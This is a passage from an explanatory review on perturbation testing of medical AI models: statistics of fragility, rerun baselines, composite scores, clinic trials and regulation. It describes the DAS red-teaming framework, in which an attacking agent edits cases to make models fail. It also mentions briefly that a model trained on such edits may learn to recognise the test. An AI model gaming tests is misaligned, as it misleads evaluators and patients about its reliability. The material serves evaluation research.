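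Clinicians have to check the last of these for each question. Ideally, they would answer the edited case without seeing the answer key and point out any details that conflict. Three physicians reviewed each of Kim and colleagues' questions, but they voted on whether it was reasonable for a medical graduate to answer, and a question can meet that standard and still have a second defensible answer.

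Even careful checking doesn't always produce a single correct answer. For *Green Shielding*, two clinicians independently corrected the reference lists for 50 patient questions. They agreed that 10 of the lists were missing at least one dangerous condition, and that only one list included any that should be removed. The error rates rose substantially when Li and colleagues counted every correction that either clinician made. Li and colleagues attribute much of this increase to the patients' messages, which were often too vague for the clinicians to agree on what belonged in the lists. In such cases, one clinician's approval is not enough to establish the correct answer to an edited version.

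## Measuring fragility and separating it from chance

A perturbation test records a model's answer to each question before and after a change. Most measures of fragility come from sorting the n questions into four groups.

| | Right after the change | Wrong after the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | a | b (lost) |
| **Wrong before** | c (gained) | d |

Accuracy is (a + b)/n before the change and (a + c)/n after it, which gives three measures:

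accuracy drop = (b − c)/n

relative drop = (b − c)/(a + b)

share of questions whose correctness changed = (b + c)/n

For example, DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 right answers to 57 on the 68 questions of the MedQA experiment with NOTA substitution. Its accuracy fell by 6/68, or 8.8 percentage points, and its relative drop was 6/63, or 9.5%.

The flip rate counts every change of answer, including a change from one wrong answer to another, so it is at least (b + c)/n when the correct answer stays the same. This doesn't hold for NOTA substitution or tests that change the correct answer, because a model has to change its answer to stay right. In those tests, (b + c)/n is the more useful figure.

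The relative drop in accuracy understates the fragility of weak models such as Llama-2-7B-Chat, which start close to chance. Testers can correct for this by dividing the drop by the model's original accuracy above chance. On MMLU with NOTA, the relative drops were about 28% for Llama and 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But with chance at 25%, Llama lost 11 of its 15 points above chance (73%) and Claude lost 46 of its 61 (75%). By this measure, they were about equally fragile.

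### Drops that hide changes

The accuracy drop can be zero even when a model's answers change, because losses and gains cancel. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. After the options are shuffled, it gets 10 of those 80 wrong and 10 of the other 20 right. Its accuracy is still 80%, but 20% of its answers changed between right and wrong. If it also switched from one wrong answer to another on 4 more questions, the flip rate, which counts every changed answer, is 24%.

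Something close to this happened in the brain-scan study by Khoramfar and colleagues, which changed the order of the slices in four ways for 90 patients. This gave 360 comparisons with the original diagnosis for each model, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on each type of scan. On the contrast-enhanced scans, GPT-5.4 changed its diagnosis 25 times, 12 times from right to wrong and 13 times from wrong to right. Its flip rate was 6.9%, but its average accuracy rose by only 0.3 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro also changed its diagnosis 25 times, but 16 changes were from right to wrong and 9 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by 1.9 points.

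The accuracy drop is the right measure for estimating how many patients will receive a wrong diagnosis, while the flip rate is better for finding out whether the diagnosis depends on something irrelevant. But some flips would have happened even without the perturbation, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

### Temperature and repeated runs

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a score z and then usually picks one at random, with a probability that depends on a setting called the temperature, T:

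P(token) ∝ exp(z/T)

Lowering the temperature makes the model more likely to pick the highest-scoring token, and at zero it always does. Suppose a model answers the question about the man with painful urination in a single token, and at a temperature of 1 it chooses chlamydia 60% of the time and syphilis 40%. The table shows how often two runs of the unchanged question would give different answers.

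| Temperature | Chlamydia | Syphilis | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 48% |
| 0.7 | 64% | 36% | 46% |
| 0.3 | 79% | 21% | 33% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The effect is harder to predict for a model that reasons before it answers, since the temperature affects every token of the reasoning too.

A temperature of zero removes the random choice, but commercial services can still return different answers because small rounding differences in the calculation can change which token scores highest. Zero temperature can also exaggerate the effect of a perturbation. If there are two possible answers and an edit lowers the probability of chlamydia from 51% to 49%, the model's answer flips every time.

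Evaluators can instead run the model at the temperature people will use and repeat the test with several seeds. A seed is a number that determines the random choices, so running the same question with different seeds shows how much the answers vary by chance. Using one seed for both versions of a question doesn't remove this variation, because the same random numbers can lead to different tokens once the text has changed.

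### The rerun baseline

The rerun baseline is the flip rate when the tester asks the unchanged question again. If 14% of answers change after an edit and 12% change on a rerun, the edit accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the change.

For a single question, let p(x) be the probability that the model gives answer x to the original version, and q(x) the probability that it gives x after the change. The chance of a flip is then

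rerun: 1 − Σ p(x)²

after the change: 1 − Σ p(x) q(x)

where the sums cover all possible answers. A model that picks at random among three answers has a rerun flip rate of 1 − 3 × (1/3)², or 67%. A tester who had only the perturbed result could mistake this guessing for extreme sensitivity to the edit.

Subtracting only the original version's baseline can also hide a real effect. Suppose the model again chooses chlamydia 60% of the time and syphilis 40%, but always chooses chlamydia once the tester adds a positive chlamydia test. The two versions disagree 40% of the time, which is less than the 48% rerun baseline, so the edit seems to have had no effect. The tester can avoid this by rerunning both versions and subtracting the average of their baselines. The altered version always gives the same answer, so its baseline is 0%, the average is 24%, and the excess disagreement is 16 percentage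 points. In general, this excess equals ½ Σ (p(x) − q(x))², where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of answer x before and after the edit. It is zero only if the edit leaves every probability unchanged.

Two runs per question are enough to estimate the baseline for a large benchmark. With 1,000 questions and a true baseline of 10%, the estimate would usually be within about 2 percentage points. Identifying which questions are unstable takes many more runs of each.

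A rerun baseline matters more for the flip rate than for the accuracy drop, because random losses and gains tend to cancel in the drop, while every random change adds to the flip rate. Near-equal losses and gains, like those after the anxious sentence in *Green Shielding*, could come from chance or from a sentence that helped on some questions and harmed on others. Rerunning the unchanged questions would distinguish the two.

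Khoramfar and colleagues shuffled the slices in three different orders for some models. Repeating the shuffle shows whether the result depends on one unlucky order. But it doesn't show how often rerunning the model on the slices in their original order would change the diagnosis, so it can't replace a rerun baseline.

### Worst-case accuracy

Worst-case accuracy gives a model credit for a question only if it answers all k versions correctly:

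worst-case accuracy = (questions answered correctly in all k versions)/n

The share of items that a model answers correctly in all k versions falls as k increases, even if the model has no specific weakness. The same is true of the score for Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets. If a model answers each version correctly with probability p, independently of the others, the expected share is p^k. For example, a model with a 90% chance of answering each version correctly would be expected to get all five versions right for 59% of items.

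How fast it falls depends on how the errors are spread over the questions. The table compares two imaginary models that both average 90%. One has a 90% chance of getting each question right, while the other always gets the same 80% of the questions right and has a 50% chance on each of the rest.

| Versions (k) | 90% chance on every question | Certain on 80%, 50% chance on the rest |
|---|---|---|
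| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 85% |
| 5 | 59% | 81% |
| 10 | 35% | 80% |
| 20 | 12% | 80% |

A worst-case score of 59% over five paraphrases could mean that the model is sensitive to wording, or only that it makes occasional random errors on all questions. A fair comparison is the worst-case score over five runs of each unchanged question. If that is also 59%, the paraphrases have not lowered the score beyond what random errors would. Comparing two models also requires using the same number of paraphrases for both.

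A search for failures needs the same control. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* used the DAS red-teaming framework on 192 open-ended health cases. Each case had physicians' criteria for a good response, such as referring the patient to an emergency department. If a model initially met a criterion, an attacking agent altered the case to make the model violate it. The agent could add a distracting story, bait to provoke a reasoning error, or a physiologically impossible detail.

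This procedure can record losses but not gains, because it starts only from cases the model got right. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of failing each of those cases when asked again. One harmless edit per case would then produce a failure rate of 10%, and five attempts per case would raise it to 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. Attacks that succeed much more often than this reveal a real weakness, but the failure rate still needs to be compared with the rate from the same number of unchanged reruns.

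### Testing a drop for chance

McNemar's test estimates how easily chance could produce an accuracy drop. It uses only the questions whose correctness changed. If the perturbation has no overall effect, each of these is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

p = 2 × P(X ≥ the larger of b and c)

Here X is the number of heads in b + c tosses, and the factor of 2 allows for an imbalance in either direction. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

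Bedi and colleagues used this test in the MedQA experiment and reported a significant decline for all six models. They give each model's total correct before and after the NOTA substitution, but not how many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. DeepSeek-R1's total fell by 6. It had missed 5 of the original questions, so anywhere from 0 to 5 answers could have changed from wrong to right.

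| Lost | Gained | Exact p |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.18 |
| 11 | 5 | 0.21 |

DeepSeek-R1's decline is significant by the exact test only if none of its answers changed from wrong to right. A common approximation compares (b − c)²/(b + c) with a standard distribution and gives p = 0.03 for the split of 7 and 1, but it is unreliable with only eight changed answers. Bedi and colleagues don't specify in the article which version of the test they used.

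The conclusion for the other five models holds however their net losses split between questions lost and gained. o3-mini had a net loss of 11 questions and could have gained at most 3. Even with 14 lost and 3 gained, the p-value is 0.013. For the remaining four models, the least favourable split gives a p-value of 0.003 or lower.

A confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop might have settled the matter, but the published one doesn't fit a sample of 68 questions. Bedi and colleagues describe using the bootstrap, which draws a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the drop. They did this 1,000 times, and the interval covers the middle 95% of the results. With 68 questions, every recalculated drop would be a multiple of 1/68, but the limits for DeepSeek-R1, 2.70% and 18.92%, are 2/74 and 14/74. The limits for the other five models are also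 multiples of 1/74.

The intervals therefore seem to come from a set of 74 questions. Their midpoints are also 1 to 4 points higher than the drops they accompany. The researchers may have removed six questions late in the study and updated the scores, but forgotten to update the intervals. A note to the table also attributes the intervals to McNemar's test instead of the bootstrap.

The width of DeepSeek-R1's interval hints at how its net loss splits into losses and gains. If the net loss in the larger set was 8, the midpoint of the interval, 8 losses and no gains would give a slightly narrower interval than the published one. With 9 losses and 1 gain, the limits would be almost exactly 2/74 and 14/74. DeepSeek-R1 may therefore also have gained a question among the 68, which would put its p-value at 0.07 or higher.

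A p-value of 0.07 would not show that the substitution had no effect on DeepSeek-R1. With so few questions, the data would be compatible with a true drop near zero or one of more than 15 points. DeepSeek-R1 would still be much less fragile than Llama-3.3-70B, which lost 38 points.

### Two results from one shuffle

Gu and colleagues shuffled the answer options of 175 image questions and tested GPT-5 with and without the images. After shuffling, its number of correct answers fell from 66 to 56 without the images and rose from 116 to 124 with them. They interpreted the drop as evidence of a shortcut but acknowledged that the rise might be due to chance.

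McNemar's test treats losses and gains alike, so both results need the same scrutiny. The preprint gives only the totals, but the table shows how the p-values depend on the number of questions whose correctness changed.

| Questions whose correctness changed | p for a net loss of 10 | p for a net gain of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

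We can roughly estimate how many changes to expect with a simple model of guessing. Suppose, as before, that GPT-5 knew 22% of the answers without images and guessed the other 78%. If it guessed afresh each time, a guessed answer would change from right to wrong or the reverse with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%. We would then expect 0.78 × 0.32 × 175, or about 44 changes, which gives a p-value of about 0.17 for the net loss. With images, by the same reasoning, GPT-5 knew 58% of the answers, so we would expect about 24 changes, which gives a p-value of about 0.15 for the net gain.

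By this estimate, chance could explain the loss about as easily as the gain. But GPT-5 may not make a new guess each time. In two of the three examples Gu and colleagues print, GPT-5 without the image chose the same diagnosis before and after the shuffle. In the third, it changed from a wrong answer to the right one. If most of its guesses are stable, fewer answers would change by chance, and both results would be stronger evidence of a real effect.

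The other models give some support to Gu and colleagues' interpretation. Without images, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a net loss of 7 questions and o3 of 11, while o4-mini had none. With GPT-5 included, the four models had a net loss of 28. If all four guessed afresh and independently, chance would produce a difference this large, about two standard deviations from zero, roughly one time in 28. With images, the same four had a net gain of 11, only about one standard deviation from zero.

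However, the four models answered the same questions and may have learned from the same websites, so their results aren't independent. If the testers used one shuffled order for all four models, and that order happened to be unhelpful, it could have affected them all. Repeating the test with ten different shuffles and ten runs in the original order would be much more informative.

### Many responses from few questions

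The tests above assume that each question contributes one independent result. Some studies instead count several responses to versions of the same case. If each case has m versions and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same case, the number of independent responses that would give equally precise results is approximately

effective sample size = total responses/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If responses to different versions of the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 120 trials in Gu and colleagues' image-swap test (probably three for each of 40 questions) give about as much information as 60 independent trials. At the same correlation, the ChatGPT Health test's 960 responses to 60 cases give about as much information as 113 independent responses. The margin of error for a rate near 50% is then about 9 points, compared with 3 if all 960 responses were independent. A bootstrap can account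 for the correlation by resampling whole cases, with all their versions, instead of single responses.

Running many tests makes false positives more likely. Khoramfar and colleagues' study has 48 combinations of model, type of scan and change. Testing each one at the 0.05 level would produce two or three significant results on average, even if none of the changes had any effect. Testers can reduce this risk by naming the main comparison in advance or by using a stricter threshold.

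### A composite robustness score

Gu and colleagues also combined five of their six tests into one robustness score. Each test gives a fragility value f between 0 and 1, and the score is the average of 1 − f:

R = [(1 − f₁) + (1 − f₂) + (1 − f₃) + (1 − f₄) + (1 − f₅)]/5

The table lists the five components and their values for GPT-5 and GPT-4o from the preprint's results. A change in the unpenalised direction counts as zero.

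| Test | How f is calculated | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image removed, all NEJM and JAMA questions | Points lost, weighted by number of questions, divided by 100 | 0.075 | 0.123 |
| Image removed, 175 questions that need it | Points above the 20% chance level, divided by 80 | 0.221 | 0 |
| Options shuffled, no image | Points lost, divided by 100 | 0.057 | 0.029 |
| Distractors replaced | Weighted sum of three changes | 0.173 | 0.121 |
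| Image swapped | Points lost, divided by 100 | 0.317 | 0 |
| **Average fragility** | | **0.169** | **0.055** |
| **Robustness score** | | **0.83** | **0.95** |

The distractor component is the sum of half the accuracy lost without images when all four distractors are replaced, 0.3 times the accuracy gained with images, and 0.2 times the accuracy gained without images when "Unknown" replaces one distractor. For GPT-5, this is 0.5 × 0.177 + 0.3 × 0.246 + 0.2 × 0.052 = 0.173.

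By the same formula, o3 and o4-mini each score 0.85 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 0.82. GPT-4o, the least accurate of these five models, is therefore by far the most robust. Gu and colleagues use the score to argue that newer models may be at least as brittle as older ones, despite their higher accuracy.

GPT-4o's lead comes almost entirely from two components on which its fragility score is zero. On the 175 questions that need an image, it usually refused to answer without one, which is sensible. But it scored zero on the image-swap test because its accuracy on the original questions was already low, at 36.7%. Its accuracy on the substituted images was 41.7%, below GPT-5's 51.7%.

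The first two components also conflict, because the first penalises a model for losing accuracy when the image is missing and the second penalises it for keeping accuracy. GPT-4o's refusals therefore count against it in the first and for it in the second. The distractor component penalises GPT-5 again for the same 17.7 points above chance, because it lost them when the testers replaced all four distractors.

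The robustness score can rank a model that guesses at random above a perfect one. Apart from random variation, the guesser would score 20% on every five-option test, whatever the testers changed, so its robustness score would be 1.00. A perfect model would answer every question correctly when it has enough information and abstain when it doesn't, so it would abstain on the 175 questions without their images. If all of those are among the 1,884 questions in the first test, it would lose at least 9.3 points there, and its robustness score would be at most 0.98.

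Changing the weights would not fix this, because correct answers never count toward the score. Reporting each test separately, with accuracy before and after the change, would at least make the guesser easy to spot. It would also let readers ignore tests that don't apply to their intended use. For example, a hospital whose software never shows the model a list of options has little reason to consider the results of a test that shuffles them.

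Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing robustness tests according to the priorities of each medical task and setting them out in a specification beforehand. Their proposal covers biomedical foundation models, which are large models trained on medical data that can perform many tasks. A single general score would be especially hard to interpret for such models. A team following this advice would have to decide, before running any model, whether a correct answer without the image counts for or against the model.

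## The case for perturbation testing before clinical use

Several research groups argue that developers and hospitals should run perturbation tests before they use a model on patients. The argument has four premises:

1. A high benchmark score can rest on shortcuts, so it may not carry over to cases that lack those cues.
2. Clinical inputs vary in wording, completeness and image quality.
3. Testers can find some of the resulting failures cheaply, before any patient is at risk.
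4. They can repeat the tests on every new version of a model.

GPT-5 scored above chance on image questions without being given the images, which supports the claim about shortcuts. The claim about cost is also plausible. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report that the language model in their Kenyan trial cost an average of $0.04 per patient. At that price, running 500 cases in two versions, twice each, would cost about $80. Paying clinicians to check the altered cases would cost far more, but still much less than a trial.

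These premises are a good reason to run the tests, but they don't establish how much fragility is acceptable or that a model that passes is safe.

The groups also differ in what they recommend. Gu and colleagues want developers to report stress tests alongside accuracy, and want auditors to use the results when assessing new models. Bedi and colleagues would keep models in supporting roles until their accuracy holds up on unfamiliar questions. Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) applies similar ideas to models that are trained on health records and simulate a patient's future. If 60 of 100 simulated futures include a hospital readmission, for example, such a model would report a 60% risk. The article recommends checking whether the model relies on administrative shortcuts such as discharge codes, whether its stated risks match what happens to patients, and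 whether it works on a different patient population.

### Tests that change with the model

*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (*Nature Health*, July 2026) makes the most ambitious proposal. Its DAS framework uses language models to write altered versions of a case, adapting each new version to the tested model's earlier answers.

The researchers applied DAS to 16 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each model, they sampled 100 MedQA questions it had answered correctly. Some edits added distracting stories, misleading opinions, extra options or impossible measurements. Others replaced the correct answer with a version of "none of the above" or reversed the question to ask which options were wrong. After up to five rounds of edits, the median model had failed on 94% of its questions. The most robust model, o4-mini,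 failed on 69%.

These are worst-case results, since a patient who words a question badly is not choosing words to make the model fail. Even so, the models were clearly fragile to these edits. A model with an independent 43% chance of failing each round would fail on 94% of questions within five rounds. Nearly all the models failed within three rounds, which would require about a 61% chance per round.

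Some of the edits also made the questions harder. Reversing the question caused the most failures, at an average rate of 60%. The model then had to list every option except the original answer, and a partial list counted as wrong. When an edit introduced an impossible measurement, such as a body temperature of 48°C, the correct answer became a new option stating that the text contained false information. A model that assumed the number was a typo and chose the right treatment would fail.

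Two physicians checked samples of the edits and judged 96% of the reversed questions and 97% of the impossible measurements valid, but only 86% of the questions with extra options. DAS stops as soon as the model's answer differs from the answer key, so it is especially likely to stop at a question whose key is wrong.

Most of the evidence for perturbation testing comes from multiple-choice questions, but clinical work is rarely multiple choice. The DAS researchers therefore also tested models on 192 open-ended cases from the HealthBench benchmark. After one edit per case, the six models that had done best on the original cases violated a previously met criterion in 76% of cases on average.

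Repeated attempts can't explain this result, but the researchers don't report how often the answers change when the same questions are rerun without edits. In a separate test of bias, they added a sentence designed to trigger a bias, such as deference to a senior colleague. They handled chance better in this test by asking each question five times before and after the edit and comparing the majority answers, which differed in 81% of cases.

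Under the proposal, every model update would automatically trigger a new round of DAS testing, with the results in a public registry. *Gaps in the Benchmark* (2026), a summary from MCML, a research centre to which several of the researchers belong, calls this a "living audit". To compare models fairly, testers would need a fixed set of cases alongside the changing one.

### Missing and contradictory evidence

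In *MedBench v5*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on cases that unfold over several turns, as a consultation does. They made eight versions of each of 90 cases, 720 in all. One version was unchanged, and the other seven used every combination of three edits: leaving out important results, adding a contradictory statement, and delaying results until a later turn. A separate model judged each conversation.

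One measure was how often a model settled on a diagnosis before it had enough evidence. The table shows the results for two models on the cases with images.

| Version | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Results left out | 7% | 29% |
| Results delayed | 0% | 27% |
| Results left out and others delayed | 33% | 53% |
| All three edits | 0% | 7% |

Only 15 cases had images, so 33% is five cases. Even so, the increase for Gemini is large enough to take seriously. Both models did better when the case also contained a contradiction, perhaps because the contradiction alerted them that something was wrong. GPT-5.5 settled too early in 40% of the unchanged cases and 27% of those with results left out, so editing a case doesn't always make premature settling more common.

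Ding and colleagues also conclude that the edits disrupt the detection of contradictions, but their results for Gemini don't support this. Gemini detected at least 93% of contradictions in every version where they had added one. Its low scores, between 30% and 50%, came from versions with no added contradiction, where it isn't clear what the model should have detected.

The study strengthens the case for testing with incomplete information, since models from 2026 still sometimes diagnose too early. It also shows that such tests don't need answer options. Testers can score whether the model notices that information is missing, what it asks about, and whether it changes its diagnosis when it receives the result.

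### Evidence from clinics

A trial can measure directly whether patients do better or worse, while perturbation tests give only indirect evidence. The best evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the notes of clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care after three years of training and a year's internship. A green signal means no concern, yellow is advisory, and red is a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

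*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. The team included staff from Penda and OpenAI. Independent physicians rated the records of a sample of visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. But in follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

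The later randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The estimated effect was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the data were compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more.

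An expert panel rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes as appropriate more often. Independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events to the tool. Michigan Public (2026) describes one visit in which the tool may have made a difference. Njeri, a clinician, said she would normally have sent a child home, but AI Consult led her to refer him to a specialist, who confirmed a diagnosis that may require surgery.

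Better notes don't necessarily lead to better care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues tested a similar tool at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, 2026). Health workers wrote a care plan for each of 660 patients, then revised it after reading a language model's advice. A physician also examined each patient and provided the actual treatment. For 491 of the patients, the physician later compared the two plans without knowing which was which.

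Academic physicians who only read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The advice led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary tract infection. At Penda, the reviewers who assessed errors also had only the records, so the reported error reductions may overstate the benefit to patients.

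### Whether fragility predicts harm

GPT-4o, the model behind AI Consult, did badly on many perturbation tests, including those with NOTA, false medical opinions and DAS. Yet the Kenyan trial found no sign that the tool was unsafe. A hospital that rejected GPT-4o because of those results might have rejected a tool that was safe for this purpose.

AI Consult used the model in a setting where its errors were less likely to cause harm, though. The clinician examined the patient and wrote the notes, the prompt included local guidelines, and the model only commented. Most patients in either group recovered. The University of Nebraska Medical Center summary of the ChatGPT Health test describes a riskier use, in which the tool advises patients directly, without a clinician reviewing the advice first. An error in that advice can lead a patient to stay at home in an emergency.

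The same flip rate can therefore matter a lot in one use and hardly at all in another. The Kenyan studies did not measure flip rates, so they can't show whether patients did worse when the model's advice was unstable. Researchers could find out from the trial's existing records. An expert panel rated 1,000 of the tool's red alerts for safety. Researchers could reword the notes behind those alerts, run the model again, and check whether the alerts that changed were the ones the panel had judged unsafe.

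Until someone does this, a flip rate is a reason to investigate a model, not an estimate of how many patients it will harm. An individual failure can be more informative. If a model downgrades an urgent case to routine because a relative plays down the symptoms, a clinician can judge the likely consequences without a trial.

### Clinicians as a safeguard

The Nigerian study gives reason to doubt another objection, that clinicians' checks can keep a model's errors from reaching patients. The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, which were about as likely to move a plan's tests and prescriptions away from the physician's choices as towards them. Health workers had been warned that the advice might be wrong. They followed about a third of the recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones.

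These health workers had less training than physicians, who might have done better. The workers also knew their plans would not affect the patient's treatment, so they may have taken less care.

In the Kenyan trial, the expert panel judged 91.8% of the 1,000 red alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The panel considered only 28.4% of these decisions justified. Most of the unjustified decisions were poor responses to good advice, since at least 634 of the 716 involved alerts that the panel had judged mostly or definitely safe and appropriate.

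Both studies suggest that clinicians who review a model's advice can accept bad advice and reject good advice. Testers could measure this directly by showing clinicians the model's answers to altered cases and recording how many errors they correct. The results would be a better guide to risk than the model's error rate alone.

### Trials and new model versions

Trials are slow compared with how quickly models change. Agweyu and colleagues' trial finished enrolling patients in July 2025, and the journal accepted the results in June 2026. By then, Ding and colleagues were testing GPT-5.5. Penda designed AI Consult to make switching models easy, but the trial's results apply to the tool with GPT-4o. After a switch, a clinic could rerun a set of perturbation tests within days, while repeating the trial would take a year or more.

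Testers can also use perturbations to look for failures that are too rare or dangerous to study in patients. A trial might include only a few people with a brain bleed, but testers can prepare hundreds of such cases.

Testing a model in isolation misses faults that appear when people use it. Before launching AI Consult, Penda's staff found that acknowledging one red alert could trigger another before the clinician had finished typing. The tool also raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, which would have encouraged clinicians to ignore them. Editing a patient's case would not have revealed the repeated alerts, because the software around the model caused them. Perturbation tests therefore can't replace a trial, and are best used before one and after later updates.

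### Training on known perturbations

A developer can train a model on the kinds of edits that testers use. After such training, Tam and colleagues' small Llama model correctly chose "none of the above" far more often but was hardly any better at ordinary questions.

The DAS researchers acknowledge that developers could do the same with DAS's edits, even though DAS writes new examples each time. They also suggest training models on the failures that DAS finds. That could improve the models, but a good DAS score would then no longer be independent evidence.

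Training on perturbations is legitimate if it teaches a model to point out that a scan is missing and the model does so with real patients. But the model may instead learn to recognise the test, for example by choosing any option that mentions false information. An outside tester can check for this by keeping some kinds of edit private and expressing the same problem in different ways. Including unaltered cases also helps, because a model that always reports missing information would do badly on them.

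### A protocol for a radiology triage note

Suppose a hospital wants a vision-language model to draft a triage note for each head CT scan. The model receives the scan and the referring doctor's request. Its note gives the main finding and an urgency level (immediate, same day or routine). A radiologist reads every scan, but starts with those marked immediate. The main danger is that a patient with a bleed waits too long because the model marked the scan as routine.

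The testers would first read a few hundred past requests and look at the scans to see how the inputs vary, then base their edits on that variation. The table shows some possible edits to a case with a visible bleed.

| Variation | Edit | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Shorthand | Shorten "fell at home, takes warfarin" to "fall, on warf" | Bleed, immediate |
| Missing history | Delete the mention of warfarin, a blood thinner | Bleed, immediate |
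| Misleading opinion | Add "probably just a migraine" | Bleed, immediate |
| Patient movement | Blur the scan slightly | Bleed, immediate, while the bleed is still visible |
| Incomplete scan | Remove the slices that show the bleed | States that slices are missing and asks for the full scan |
| Different finding | Substitute a normal scan | No bleed, with urgency based on the request |

Some unaltered scans should be normal, so that a model can't pass by marking everything immediate.

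Two radiologists would then read each altered case independently, without seeing the expected response. If they disagree, the testers can accept either answer or leave the case out. The testers should decide which to do before running any model, since they may be tempted to excuse an error after seeing it.

Next, the testers would run the original and altered versions at least twice each, with the settings the hospital will use. Repeat runs of the same version give a baseline for how often the model's answers change when the input does not. This baseline helps the testers find the cause of a failure, but a failure affects the patient the same way whatever its cause. The hospital's limits should therefore apply to all failures on the altered cases, not just the excess over the baseline.

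The limits should depend on how much harm a failure could do. Those in the table are only illustrations.

| Failure | Possible harm | Limit | Independent cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks a bleed as routine | Death or disability | Below 1% | About 300 with no failures |
| Marks a same-day case as routine | Delayed treatment | About 5%, measured to within 2 points | About 456 |
| Words the note differently | None | None | – |

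The figure of 456 comes from the usual formula for estimating a proportion with 95% confidence:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m²

Here p is the expected failure rate and m is the margin of error. With p = 0.05 and m = 0.02, n is about 456. If the failure rate were 10%, the same margin would require about 864 cases.

When failures are rare, testers need to know what failure rate they can rule out. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 300, this chance is 5% when p is about 1%. A test with no failures in 300 cases is therefore still compatible with a failure rate of about 1%, or one missed bleed in every 100. If testers see one failure, they need about 473 cases in total to support the same 1% limit.

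Penda's early safety audit shows why small samples can be falsely reassuring. Staff reviewed 100 outputs from the first version of AI Consult and found none unsafe among the 99 they could rate. By the same calculation, the true rate of unsafe outputs could still have been as high as 3%. In the later trial of a redesigned version, the panel judged 1.1% of red alerts unsafe and another 3.1% somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

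All these numbers refer to independent cases. If the correlation between versions is 0.5, five versions of each of 274 cases give about as much information as 456 separate cases. All 300 cases for the strictest limit must also contain a bleed. If one scan in 20 shows a bleed, the hospital would have to search about 6,000 past scans to find 300 such cases.

A model that passes could then spend a few weeks drafting notes that nobody uses, while the testers compare them with the radiologists' reports. This would catch problems that the testers did not anticipate when they designed the edits. The hospital should repeat the perturbation tests after any change to the model, the prompt or the software that prepares the scans. It should also keep its test cases private and add new ones based on errors that staff notice while using the model.

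### What regulators require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks, to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The article calls for protection against adversarial examples but sets no test method or acceptable failure rate. Article 55 requires adversarial testing of the most powerful general-purpose models, but for broad risks to society rather than for any particular clinical use.

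The duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, including triage of emergency patients. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates generative AI under the same law as other medical software. Some decision-support software is exempt, but only if it is for health professionals, lets them review the basis of its recommendations for themselves, and does not analyse medical images. The hospital's triage tool would not qualify because it analyses scans, but a text-only tool like AI Consult might.

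Manufacturers can also agree with the FDA in advance on certain changes to an AI device through a predetermined change control plan. The plan must describe the changes, their risks, and how the manufacturer will test them. Repeated perturbation tests would fit well in such a plan, but the FDA's 2024 guidance on these plans leaves the choice of tests largely to the manufacturer.

The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which covers models that take in text and images, recommends that governments require independent audits after the release of models used on a large scale. The guidance has no legal force. Its recommendation is close to the repeated audits that the DAS researchers propose, but it does not prescribe their method.

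None of these rules or recommendations requires perturbation tests by name. A manufacturer can offer other evidence that its product is robust, so a hospital that wants perturbation test results will probably have to ask for them before buying.
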